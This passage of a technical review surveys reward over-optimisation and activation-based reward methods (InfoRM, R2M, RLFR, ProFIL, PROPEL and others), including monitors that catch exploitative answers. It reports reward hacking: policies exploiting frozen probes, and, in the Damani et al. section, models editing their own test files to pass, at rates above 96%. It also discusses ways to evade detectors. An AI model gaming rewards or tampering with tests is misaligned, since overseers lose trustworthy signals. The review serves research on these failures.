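With reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and n up to 405, responses selected using GRM gained about 1.5 in gold score, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary reward model. The ordinary model's gold score stopped rising beyond a KL of about 4, while its proxy score kept rising.

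This comes close to the fair comparison the question calls for, since both proxies had the same pretrained model, labels and optimisation pressure. Their heads differed, but a GRM with the ordinary linear head also beat the ordinary model on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, by 78.3% to 68.2% with 40,000 training pairs. A more serious worry is that the gold model was also built on Mistral, so a proxy kept close to Mistral's original features might agree with the gold model partly for that reason. GRM still helped with Gemma proxies, which don't have this problem, but it helped less.

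Yang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and no KL penalty. The other methods' gold scores started to fall early in training, while GRM's rose along with its proxy score. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. These runs made only one pass over 20,000 examples, so the gold score could still decline with longer training.

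### Narrowing the representation

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, make the encoder pay for every piece of information it passes to the reward head. Let X be the text of the two answers, S the latent representation and Y the label. They maximise

I(S; Y) − β·I(X; S | Y),

where I(S; Y) measures how much S reveals about the label, and I(X; S | Y) measures how much else about the text it retains.

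These quantities are hard to compute, so Miao and colleagues optimise a bound. For each coordinate of the latent vector, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread q, and the head receives μ + qε, where ε is random noise. The loss adds β times the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution to the Bradley–Terry loss. For one coordinate this divergence is

½(μ² + q² − 1 − ln q²).

A coordinate with μ = 0 and q = 1 incurs no penalty but contains only noise. To pass information, the encoder has to move the mean or reduce the spread, and either change increases the penalty.

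Does this remove length? In the earlier example, knowing which answer is longer provides 0.12 bits of information about the label. Storing it takes 1 bit, of which 0.88 have nothing to do with the label. It is worth storing in full as long as 0.12 exceeds 0.88β, or β is below about 0.13. A feature that predicts 95% of choices would be worth storing up to a β of about 2.5. So the bottleneck discards weak predictors first, whether they are spurious or real. If length predicted 95% of choices, the bottleneck would keep it. (These thresholds apply to the ideal objective, not to the bound that Miao and colleagues train on.)

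On a dozen datasets, policies trained with InfoRM produced much shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model. This fits the claim that the bottleneck removes some of the length bias, although a policy that had optimised its reward less would also produce shorter answers.

Miao and colleagues ran simulated tests with a gold model based on Vicuna-7B. With an ordinary proxy of 1.4 billion parameters, the gold score fell late in training while the proxy score rose. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. A small KL penalty made training with the ordinary proxy more stable, but penalties above 0.001 reduced the final gold score. InfoRM did better than the ordinary proxy at every penalty they tried.

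They then trained 7-billion-parameter chatbots on real preference data and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM's policy won 54.5% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 12.0%. Against an ordinary reward model with a tuned KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. Its lead was smaller on prompts from another source, where it roughly tied with WARM, a method that averages the weights of several reward models (30.3% wins and 29.2% losses).

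InfoRM differs from an ordinary reward model in its narrow layer, noise, penalty and multi-layer head. Results varied with β and the width of the latent vector, which suggests that the bottleneck matters, but the main comparisons don't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

### Outliers as a warning

Miao and colleagues also used the latent space to detect over-optimisation. They asked GPT-4 to flag answers that were needlessly cautious, ignored the request or repeated themselves. In that space, most flagged answers lay far from those the policy gave before reinforcement learning.

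Their Cluster Separation Index turns this into a number. It groups the trained policy's answers into clusters, measures the distance dᵢ from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer by the original policy, and adds up

Σ |Cᵢ|·dᵢ,

where |Cᵢ| is the number of answers in cluster i. During one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as the outliers appeared. Miao and colleagues propose stopping when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far.

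The reward model used for monitoring needn't be the one that provides the reward, since the outliers also showed up in InfoRM's latent space in the run where a different model provided the reward. But the monitoring model does need an information bottleneck, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space weren't necessarily over-optimised answers.

A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), instead measures each answer's Mahalanobis distance,

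√((s − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − m)),

where m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the original policy's latent vectors. This makes a given deviation count for more in directions in which the original answers varied little. Answers that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward formed a distinct group at much larger distances than normal ones.

Both measures detect unfamiliar answers, which aren't always bad. They can also miss exploitation that makes an existing failure more common. Luo and colleagues' robot already opened the wrong drawer in some runs before reinforcement learning, so later wrong-drawer runs would probably look familiar. The stopping rule could also miss a slow drift that never causes a jump.

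### Training the features to anticipate success

In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) add a loss that applies in the middle of an answer as well as at its end. They pick two positions in the preferred answer and pull the later one's activation vector towards the earlier one's. They also push a vector from the preferred answer away from one in the rejected answer. With c₊ and c₋ as the cosines for these two pairs, the full loss is

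L_preference + λ·[−log σ(c₊) − log(1 − σ(c₋))].

(The paper omits the minus signs in the bracket, but they are needed to match its description.) The aim is for activations partway through an answer to indicate whether the answer is likely to succeed.

The main tests used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, so measuring the true objective requires no gold model. Nath and colleagues trained both reward models on correct and incorrect solutions, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They then trained policies with identical PPO settings and averaged the results over four runs.

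| Policy (accuracy in %) | GSM8k | MATH | algebra222 | GSM-Hard | Asdiv | mawps | svamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.9 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 60.1 | 77.7 | 93.5 | 79.6 |
| Ordinary reward model | 79.3 | 43.4 | 65.8 | 61.1 | 77.4 | 91.6 | 78.5 |
| With the added loss | 80.5 | 45.1 | 70.9 | 62.7 | 79.5 | 93.6 | 81.2 |

Training on the ordinary reward lowered accuracy on four of the seven benchmarks. Adding the loss gave higher accuracy than the ordinary reward on all seven, with an average gain of 1.7 points, weighted by benchmark size. This comparison isolates the effect of the representation better than InfoRM's, because only the extra loss differs. However, it measures accuracy at the end of training, not at matched KL divergences, so it doesn't show whether the better reward would also hold up under stronger optimisation.

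The added loss also improved the reward model's agreement with people's choices on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, from 68.2% to 70.5%.

Nath and colleagues found that features that predict success can lead to high scores for unfinished answers that are likely to end well. This again confuses reward with value, and a policy that could collect the reward without finishing could learn to stop early. Nath and colleagues suggest separating the two signals, for example with a more flexible reward head.

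### Letting the scorer read the policy

When a reward model is fitted only once, the policy's answers gradually come to differ from those in the training pairs. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to address this with R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's activations.

For each answer, R2M uses an attention layer to combine the policy's last-layer activations with the reward model's own representation of the text. The influence of the policy's activations grows during training. After each policy update, R2M retrains this layer and the reward head but leaves the rest of the reward model frozen. This needs no new human labels because R2M applies the Bradley–Terry loss to its own rankings, treating the answer it currently scores highest for each prompt as the winner and the lowest as the loser. A second loss,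 with a weight of 0.3, spreads out the scores within each group of answers.

Huang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with several versions of the reward. They report its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which automatically compares chatbot answers.

| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, frozen | 28.4 |
| Ordinary, with further training on preference pairs beforehand | 30.5 |
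| Ordinary, with only the head retrained on its own scores | 31.0 |
| R2M without retraining | 24.4 |
| R2M with noise in place of the policy's activations | 25.4 |
| R2M | 34.5 |

On a summarisation task, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The Llama policy moved further from its starting point with R2M than with the ordinary reward, yet its answers were better and shorter. This is evidence in R2M's favour, because greater movement usually makes over-optimisation more likely. The higher reward reported during training is much weaker evidence, because R2M had changed the scorer.

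The comparison with noise shows that R2M uses the activations, but it exaggerates their benefit, because the noise lowered the win rate below that of the frozen model. Retraining only the head accounts for 2.6 of the 6.1 points gained. The remaining 3.5 could come from the policy's activations, the extra attention layer or the way R2M recomputes its scores before each update. Taking the activations from a frozen copy of the starting policy would test whether they need to be current, and would also prevent the policy from influencing its own scorer.

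That influence is indirect, because the training algorithm treats each score as a fixed number when it updates the policy. It doesn't push the activations straight towards values that the head scores highly. But each update changes the activations, so the same text can later receive a different score.

The self-made labels may be a bigger risk. If two answers differ only in length and the current weight on length is positive, the longer one always gets the higher score, so in the new labels it wins every time instead of 70% of the time. No finite weight satisfies σ(w) = 1, so each round of retraining increases the weight on length. Huang and colleagues argue that their second loss doesn't amplify random errors, because these cancel out on average, but a consistent bias towards length wouldn't cancel out.

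In the R2M experiments, this feedback loop caused no visible harm. After training, R2M matched 77.4% of held-out preference labels with one policy and 78.6% with another, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model. Such a large improvement without new labels is surprising enough to need independent replication. Anyone using the method should keep a separate frozen reward model, or fresh human labels, to check the scorer as it changes.

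### Pairwise rewards from images

The same loss works for robots. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) froze a DINOv3 image encoder and a text encoder and trained only a head on top of them. The head takes two camera views and a description of the goal and returns one score. It uses the vectors for every image patch because a single summary vector could lose the positions of objects.

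The training pairs came from 24 simulated tasks, most of them in Meta-World+, a revised version of the benchmark that Fu and colleagues used. The simulator's hand-written reward determined which state in each pair was better. Krack and colleagues included both expert and random behaviour, so the head also learned from states that no successful demonstration would contain. GORDON's success classifier had no such examples.

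On new runs of the training tasks, the model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalised scale. It did worse on larger differences, partly because a cube just slipping from the gripper looks almost the same as one held firmly. After a simple correction, its predicted probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average.

The model transferred poorly to a new task. Its accuracy fell from 93% when scoring drawer opening, the task it was trained on, to 51% when scoring drawer closing, which is about chance. Krack and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulator's reward for closing the drawer, which is nearly all-or-nothing, so random runs contain few meaningful differences to rank. On expert runs, the rank correlation with the true reward fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

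They then trained policies from scratch on eight of the training tasks. The policies received a reward for success, plus potential-based shaping with the model's score as the potential Φ. Most of the tasks were solvable within a million steps with this shaping or with the simulator's own detailed reward, but not with the success reward alone. The policies did not solve the assembly task with any of these rewards.

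Krack and colleagues caution that shaping may not be guaranteed to preserve the best policy, because a camera image can hide part of the state. This seems too cautious for fixed cameras, where the state determines the image. The score is therefore still a function of the state, and the potentials cancel as before. Hidden objects can make the guidance less useful, but they don't change which policy is best.

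These results show that frozen image features contain enough information to guide learning on familiar tasks, but not that the learned reward resists over-optimisation, because the simulator's success signal still defined the task. The experiment also compared rewards rather than encoders, so it doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from DINOv3.

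## Rewarding what a language model's activations indicate

Krack and colleagues could take their labels from a simulator, but no simulator can check whether a paragraph of history is true. A grader has to look up each claim, and a long answer may contain dozens. The activations of a language model processing the same answer may already represent which claims are doubtful. If so, a probe can read this from the activations in a single pass and supply the reward.

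### From an expensive grader to a cheap score

The procedure has four steps.

1. The original model, before any of this training, writes many outputs, and an expensive grader labels them.
2. A frozen copy of that model reads the outputs, and the designer fits a probe that predicts the labels from the copy's activations.
3. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes new outputs. The frozen copy reads each one and the probe scores it.
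4. The training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

No gradient passes through the probe. If x is the prompt, y the text that the policy π writes and R(y) the probe's score, the expected reward changes with the policy's weights according to

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y)·∇log π(y | x)].

The algorithm uses the probe's score only to multiply the gradient of the policy's log-probability, so it never computes which change in the activations would raise the score. If it did, it could push the activations towards vectors that no real text produces, where the probe's output is meaningless.

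Freezing the copy adds a separate protection because the same text always gets the same score, however far the policy's activations have drifted. The policy can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. Huang and colleagues' R2M lacks this protection because its scorer uses activations from the policy as it changes.

### Correcting false claims

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire call their version "reinforcement learning from feature rewards" (RLFR). They used it to reduce hallucinations, meaning claims that the evidence doesn't support, in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT.

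The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Gemma, with access to web search. Gemma answered each of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history several times. Gemini extracted about 5 million checkable claims from the answers and judged 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported, leaving the rest undecided. Gemma then received each unsupported claim again and maintained, corrected or retracted it. Gemini graded the results and found that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

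These labels trained four probes on the frozen model's activations.

| Probe | What it predicts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Which words belong to the same checkable claim | Finding claims |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | Deciding when to intervene |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the claim without adding an error | Reward |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right claim | Reward |

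All four use attention to weigh different words, so they are more flexible than a linear probe. On held-out claims, the classification probe gave an unsupported claim a higher score than a supported one 94% of the time. It did less well in use, on claims that the localisation probe had marked out. About 85% of the claims it flagged were unsupported, and it caught 56% of all unsupported claims.

Training ran for 360 steps. In each batch, the policy wrote 32 responses to each of 1,024 flagged claims. The correction or retraction probe scored the responses, subject to a language model's checks on their wording. Training favoured responses that scored above the average for their claim.

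Retracting a false claim is easier than fixing it, and the policy soon retracted far more often than it fixed. By step 60 it correctly retracted 50% of the false claims that the monitor had caught, up from 13%, but fixed only 3%. Prasad and colleagues had prepared for this by capping the reward for retractions and lowering it further whenever retractions exceeded 40% of responses. By the end of training, the policy fixed 16.5% of the caught claims and correctly retracted 35.7%.

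### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Without any help, the trained policy averaged 15.8 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 17.5 for the untrained model. This reduction accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Training had rewarded only responses to flagged claims, so the improvement carried over to ordinary writing.

Placing corrections in context contributed another 35 points. As soon as the monitor flagged a claim, the system inserted the policy's correction or retraction into the answer, and the policy continued from there. It then made fewer errors in the rest of the answer, and the count fell to 9.6.

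The last 13 points came from the claims that these responses dealt with directly. The responses correctly fixed or withdrew about 3.1 false claims per answer, but they also altered or withdrew about 0.9 true ones that the monitor had flagged by mistake. The net gain of 2.2 leaves 7.4 unsupported claims, 58% fewer than 17.5.

For these figures, the policy drafted 32 responses to each flagged claim and the reward probes helped choose one. With a single draft, the reduction was still about 57%. The untrained model achieved about 31% when it used the same monitor and also inserted a single draft. Training therefore accounts for roughly 25 points, less than half of the total.

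The untrained model properly handled only 21% of the claims the monitor caught, yet inserting its responses reduced hallucinations by 26% through their effect on later text. An interruption may make the model more careful even when the correction is poor. Without insertion, the reduction was about 6% for the untrained model and 31% for the trained policy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the probes' training data reduced hallucinations by 39% with insertion and 10% without, although Prasad and colleagues evaluated only one such run.

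Another test came close to comparing the reward probes with Gemma's own written ratings, from 1 to 10, under equal optimisation. The untrained model wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, and both methods chose from the same responses, so neither could optimise further than the other. The probes' choices properly dealt with 34% of the caught claims and the ratings' choices with 22%, compared with 17% for a single response. The probes' success rate was still rising at 256 responses.

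This suggests that the activations contain a better signal than the model can express in text, but training on labels could explain much of the difference. The probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma's ratings used none. Labels probably also explain much of the difference for Luo and colleagues' drawer classifier.

### Side effects

When the monitor mistakenly flagged a true claim, the model kept the claim between 29% and 44% of the time before training and almost never afterwards. The reward gave no credit for keeping a claim, so training removed this behaviour, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result would predict for an attribute the reward omits. The damage is limited because the monitor makes this mistake only about once per answer.

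Other side effects were small. The trained policy made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply learned to say less. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little; the largest fall was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Inserted corrections disrupted about 3% of the answers that contained them. In one, the policy wrongly disclaimed knowledge of a real court case, then alternated between discussing the case and repeating the disclaimer.

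### The price and the grader

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to score every response would have cost $344,064 in search fees over the first 300 steps. Computing the probe rewards cost about $3,818, or 90 times less. This comparison leaves out the cost of grading the roughly 659,000 corrections and retractions used to train the reward probes, which would be about $23,000 at the same fee per response. Including it reduces the saving for one training run to a factor of about 13. Later runs could reuse the labels and save more, but a policy trained on Gemini's own grades might have needed fewer steps, which would make the saving smaller.

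A more serious limitation is that Gemini both labelled the training data and evaluated the final policy, with the same prompts and tools. If it consistently mislabels some kind of claim, the probes learn the mistake, the policy learns to satisfy the probes, and the evaluation counts the result as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of Gemini's judgements by hand but give no error rate. The 58% reduction is therefore in claims that Gemini labels as hallucinations, and a different grader might find a smaller reduction.

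### Stopping once the answer is known

A probe can also select which outputs a policy learns from. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) applies this to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such models often keep writing long after they have reached the answer, which the paper calls "reasoning theater". Its method, ProFIL, trains a policy to do this less.

To create the labels, they cut each chain of reasoning off after every step, tell the model to answer immediately, and check the result. For a chain y₁, y₂, … in response to problem x, the commitment point is

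c = min{t : F(x, y₁…y_t) = a*},

where F is the forced answer and a* the correct one. Every step after c gets the label 1 and every other step gets 0. The labels need no human judgement, but they do require a known correct answer.

A probe learns to predict these labels from a frozen model's activations. During training, the policy writes eight answers to each problem, a program gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0 for correctness, and the probe's average score p̄ over the steps determines whether the answer counts:

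r̃ = 1[p̄ < τ]·r,  A = 1[p̄ < τ]·(r̃ − μ)/(σ + ε).

The bracket equals 1 when p̄ is below the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r̃ over the eight answers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage A determines how strongly training makes an answer more or less likely.

Suppose four of the eight answers are correct, and the filter rejects two correct answers and one wrong one. The filtered rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The two remaining correct answers get an advantage of about 1.7, the three remaining wrong ones get about −0.6, and the three rejected ones get 0. The filter therefore gives padded correct answers no credit, but it also exempts padded wrong answers from the penalty that concise wrong answers receive.

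| Task (all figures in %) | Padding, ordinary training | Padding, ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| ToolUse (choosing software tools) | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

"Padding" is the share of answers that the frozen probe scores at 0.9 or higher, or the average share of planning blocks for ToolUse. Parekh and Goyal report reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% on GSM8K is a fall from 3 answers in 500 to none, and the 50% on MMLU-Redux is a fall from 8 to 4. The confidence intervals overlap everywhere except on LiveCodeBench.

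They also trained a policy on LiveCodeBench with a length penalty. This policy wrote slightly shorter reasoning than ProFIL's, but its padding rose to 37.4%. Shorter reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

The same probe was used for both training and measurement, so an independent check matters more than the table's results. GPT-4.1, without access to the probe's scores, judged 100 programming answers from each policy. It rated 49% of the ordinary policy's answers free of padding, compared with 73% of the probe-trained policy's. But when a second judge compared the two policies' answers side by side, it rated the ordinary policy's answer more padded in only 57% of programming pairs, which is not far from chance, compared with 71% for GSM8K and 72% for ToolUse.

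The gain on LiveCodeBench may have come with lower accuracy. At the end of training, when each policy wrote its single most likely answer, the ordinarily trained policy solved 28 of 131 problems (0.214) and the one trained with ProFIL solved 24 (0.183). The paper's main results instead use the highest accuracy that sampled answers reached at any point in training, which was 0.37 with ProFIL and 0.30 with ordinary training. With one training run per method, the difference of four problems could easily be chance.

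A filter that rejects padded answers could also plausibly cause a real loss, because it discards many of the few correct answers the policy could learn from. Under ordinary training, about 33% of the most padded third of programming answers were correct, compared with 9% of the least padded third.

### When an accurate probe teaches nothing

ProFIL's probes separated padded steps from necessary ones almost perfectly on held-out data. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, used much weaker probes and found that a probe's accuracy wasn't enough to predict whether it would work as a reward.

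PROPEL trains a policy to write practice tasks for another model, the solver. A task is useful if it is neither too easy nor impossible. For mathematics and coding puzzles, this means the solver succeeds in 1, 2 or 3 of 8 attempts. Measuring this requires running the solver repeatedly, and one attempt at a software bug can take tens of minutes. PROPEL instead labels a collection of tasks once and trains a probe on a frozen model's activations to predict which tasks are useful. The policy's reward is the probe's raw score for a valid task and a fixed penalty for an invalid one.

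Accuracy isn't enough because each update compares tasks that the policy wrote for the same prompt. If the probe gives them all the same score, the update doesn't favour any of them, even if the score is correct. A probe can be accurate on a balanced test set, where half the tasks are useful, and still give nearly the same score to everything the starting policy writes.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes this precise. That policy multiplies each output's old probability by exp(r/β). As 1/β rises from zero, the average proxy score initially rises at a rate equal to the variance of r under the starting policy. The average true value u rises at the rate

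Cov(r, u) = ρ·sd(r)·sd(u),

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true value, and sd is the standard deviation, all measured on the starting policy's outputs. If r has no spread there, the true value doesn't move.

Wolf and colleagues therefore measure the variance of each candidate reward on 512 outputs from the starting policy before training. They tested this measure with one short training run for each of 12 probes, and it had a correlation of 0.74 with the gain in reward. But most of that correlation came from the difference between mathematics and coding. Among the six coding probes, it was −0.20. The gain was also measured by the probe's own score, which should grow with variance under the formula whether or not the score tracks anything useful. Some of the variance may also lie between prompts, where it doesn't help the policy learn which task to write for a given prompt.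 The measure can rule out nearly constant rewards but can't identify the best one.

The chosen probes were only 59% to 66% accurate when useful and useless tasks were weighted equally, a measure on which guessing would score 50%. They still raised the share of useful tasks from 10.1% to 20.0% for coding puzzles aimed at a 3-billion-parameter solver. For bugs in software projects that neither the probe nor the policy had trained on, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, though this was in a single run.

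The proxy worked better than the real outcome as a reward. When Wolf and colleagues ran the solver during training and rewarded useful coding tasks directly, the share of useful tasks reached only 14.0%, and training used about 53,700 solver attempts. The probe's labels had taken 22,600. Lower reward variance may be one reason. If 10% of tasks are useful and the policy writes four per prompt, about two-thirds of the groups contain no useful task. The true outcome then gives the valid tasks in those groups the same reward, while the probe still ranks them.

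### How the frozen probe went wrong

The same experiments show a policy exploiting a frozen probe. The most common topic's share of the coding puzzles grew from 32% to 74% as the policy settled on variations of sorting a list. Some narrowing is expected when only certain tasks count as useful, but the designers wanted variety and the reward did nothing to preserve it. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the share to 69%. For a larger solver, the share was 54% with two probes and 67% with one.

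The software bugs went wrong in a different way. The target was bugs that the solver would fix in some attempts but not all.

| Bugs in the training projects | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solver fixes them every time | 61 | 18 |
| Target range | 22 | 27 |
| Solver never fixes them | 17 | 55 |

The policy had mostly learned to write harder bugs, and twice as many bugs ended up too hard as ended up in the target range. The probe's score appears to have relied on difficulty as a proxy for usefulness. That proxy works only while most bugs are too easy, so this is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

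Wolf and colleagues tried to repair the coding probe by collecting tasks that it had wrongly scored as useful and training an additional probe to reject them. When they used the lower of the two probes' scores as the reward, the largest topic fell back to 32% of tasks, and 15.3% of tasks were useful. This result comes from one run. When they used the additional probe's score alone, nearly all tasks were on a single topic and only 1.8% were useful.

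### Reading a belief without fitting a probe

A language model's output layer converts activations into probabilities for the next word, and designers can sometimes use these probabilities directly. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to mark exam answers by reasoning through a mark scheme. After each reasoning step, they append the phrase that introduces the final mark and read the probability of each possible mark. The probability-weighted average of these marks, m̂ₖ, is the model's expected mark after step k.

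Training rewards a final mark close to the examiner's mark m*. It also adds a penalty for moving too far from m* along the way,

−(1/M)·(1/T)·Σ max(0, |m̂ₖ − m*| − b),

where M is the maximum mark, T the number of steps and b the distance that goes unpunished. Suppose the question is worth 4 marks, the correct mark is 4, and b is 1. If the expected marks after four steps are 3.5, 2, 2 and 4, the two middle steps exceed the tolerance by 1 each. The penalty is then 2/(4 × 4), or 0.125, even though the final mark is right.

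Wu and colleagues took these readings from a frozen checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. Starting from that checkpoint, they did three training runs with the full reward and three with a reward based only on the final mark. On biology questions absent from training, agreement with examiners was 0.021 higher with the full reward (confidence interval 0.011 to 0.030), on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On history questions the gain was 0.012, and the confidence interval included zero.

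The supervised stage, which taught the model to repair individual mistakes in its reasoning, seems essential. In a single run that applied the penalty to the original model, agreement on new biology questions was 0.518, compared with 0.535 for the final-mark reward alone. The biology test contained only two or three questions, each with many students' answers, so it is weak evidence of how the method would do on other questions.

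This readout needs no labels beyond the examiners' marks. The reward compares every reading with the true mark, so a wrong belief can't earn credit through confidence alone. But the penalty depends on the belief itself rather than on how it changes, so it isn't potential-based shaping and can alter which policy is best. A policy might reduce the penalty by stating a likely mark early and reasoning afterwards, a habit ProFIL is meant to remove.

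### Subtracting a concept from the reward

A designer may instead know what the reward should not favour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, propose measuring an unwanted concept in the activations and subtracting its score s from the reward:

r′ = r − λs.

In the earlier example of length bias, the preference reward model added about 0.85 to the reward for each unit of length. Subtracting 0.85 per unit removes the incentive to write longer answers. If we subtracted 1.2 instead, each extra unit would lower the reward by 0.35, and the policy would learn to write answers that are too short. The derivation in the paper also assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent. If longer answers do contain more useful detail, the subtraction also removes some of the reward for detail.

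The designer has to know what a model would learn from the data before subtracting anything. Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and look for features that differ between preferred and rejected answers. They report that training on Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, made a model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

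They compare subtraction with three other ways of removing a concept from the training signal. Activation steering adds the concept to the model's activations during training, so the model does not need to learn it. Inoculation prompting does something similar with an instruction to express the concept, which the designer removes after training. Data filtering drops the examples, or the individual words, from which the model would learn the concept.

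They tested all four methods by altering 5% of the training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to introduce traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence. Each method reduced the traits substantially compared with training on the altered data alone, although filtering individual words was less reliable for traits that affect a whole answer.

The planted traits make this a favourable test, because the researchers knew what to remove and could build a separate dataset to find its direction in the activations. The subtraction also lets the policy exploit the concept score. If the score detects only obvious flattery, the policy can get the same underlying reward with subtler flattery.

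### How far a frozen scorer helps

Training a model against a detector's score can teach the model to evade the detector instead of changing the behaviour the detector was meant to measure. If the scoring model is frozen, the policy cannot evade detection by changing its activations alone, but it can still do so by writing text that the frozen model scores incorrectly.

RLFR gives fairly good evidence that this needn't happen quickly. According to Gemini's grades, the share of caught claims that the policy dealt with properly rose from 17% to 56% over the first 300 steps, so by that standard the higher probe scores reflected real improvement. The share then fell to 52% by step 360. This is not clearly over-optimisation, because the policy was moving from retractions to corrections, which are harder and which the reward favoured. But training stopped there, and Prasad and colleagues accept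 that with more optimisation, evading the probe might become easier than learning the behaviour.

They also tested whether the policy's internal representations had drifted away from the probes. When the reward probes helped to choose among 32 responses, about 55% of the caught claims ended up properly fixed or withdrawn, whether the probes read the trained policy or the frozen copy. (Parekh and Goyal describe RLFR as reading the changing policy during training, but its reward probes read a frozen model, as ProFIL's do.)

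For ProFIL, Parekh and Goyal made new forced-answer labels and found that the frozen probe still separated padded programming answers from the others perfectly before, during and after the policy's training. The probe had scored 0.928 on held-out data when they first trained it (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), so the later test may have used easier examples. The policy also stopped using headings such as "Approach" and "Solution", which had appeared in 72% of the most padded answers and 3% of the unpadded ones. The missing headings alone could explain some of the fall in the probe's score, which is why GPT-4.1's independent judgement matters.

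PROPEL's scorer was also frozen, and its policy still collapsed onto one topic and wrote too many impossible bugs. The probe measured a task's usefulness slightly inaccurately, and training favoured the tasks it overrated. This could happen without any hidden change in the activations. A frozen activation probe protects against this kind of failure no better than any other fixed reward model.

Freezing also means that the probe measures how the original model represents a piece of text, rather than what the policy was computing when it wrote it. This loses part of the appeal of using activations and keeps the reward behaviourist in Byrnes's sense. If the policy learns facts that the frozen copy doesn't know, the copy may represent a true statement and a convincing false one in almost the same way.

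## Combining the reward with behavioural training

A frozen scorer still misjudges some texts and scenes, and behavioural training can help keep the policy away from them. Designers can train on demonstrations before introducing the latent reward, use a behavioural score alongside it, or penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

### Starting from demonstrations

Training usually starts with imitation, which for language models means supervised fine-tuning. Imitation gives the policy some initial skill and determines which outputs the latent reward has to score at first. A reward head is most reliable on runs similar to those used to fit it, so designers should ideally fit it to labelled runs from the imitation-trained policy, including failed ones.

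A model trained on demonstrations can also learn their faults. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) studied arithmetic puzzles in which a model returns a solution file and a test file. The reward depends on whether the solution passes the returned test, so the model can earn it by editing the test. A tenth of the demonstrations did this. Reinforcement learning on the test result then produced tampering rates above 96%, even with KL penalties for moving away from the fine-tuned policy. The edited files shared most of their text with unedited ones, so the penalty for producing them may have been small.

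### Joining two scores

Suppose a policy can produce three outputs, each with a latent score and a behavioural score. The designer can average each output's two scores, multiply them, or use a filter that gives the latent score as the reward only when the behavioural score is at least 0.5.

| Output | Latent | Behavioural | Average | Product | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
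| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| A, after an exploit | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0 |

At first, B wins under the product and the filter, and ties with C under the average. Training then produces a version of A that the encoder encodes incorrectly, which raises A's latent score to 2.0 and makes A win under the average. Changing the weights doesn't make B win, because A wins if the behavioural score has less than 68% of the weight and C wins if it has more.

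B still scores higher under the product, but A would overtake it with a latent score above 3.6. A product therefore gives lasting protection only if the latent score has an upper limit. The filter rejects A whatever its latent score, but it does not reward better behaviour beyond the threshold.

A fourth option is a constraint. The designer maximises the average latent score while requiring an average behavioural score of at least 0.5. In practice, training maximises

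E[latent] + λ·(E[behavioural] − 0.5),

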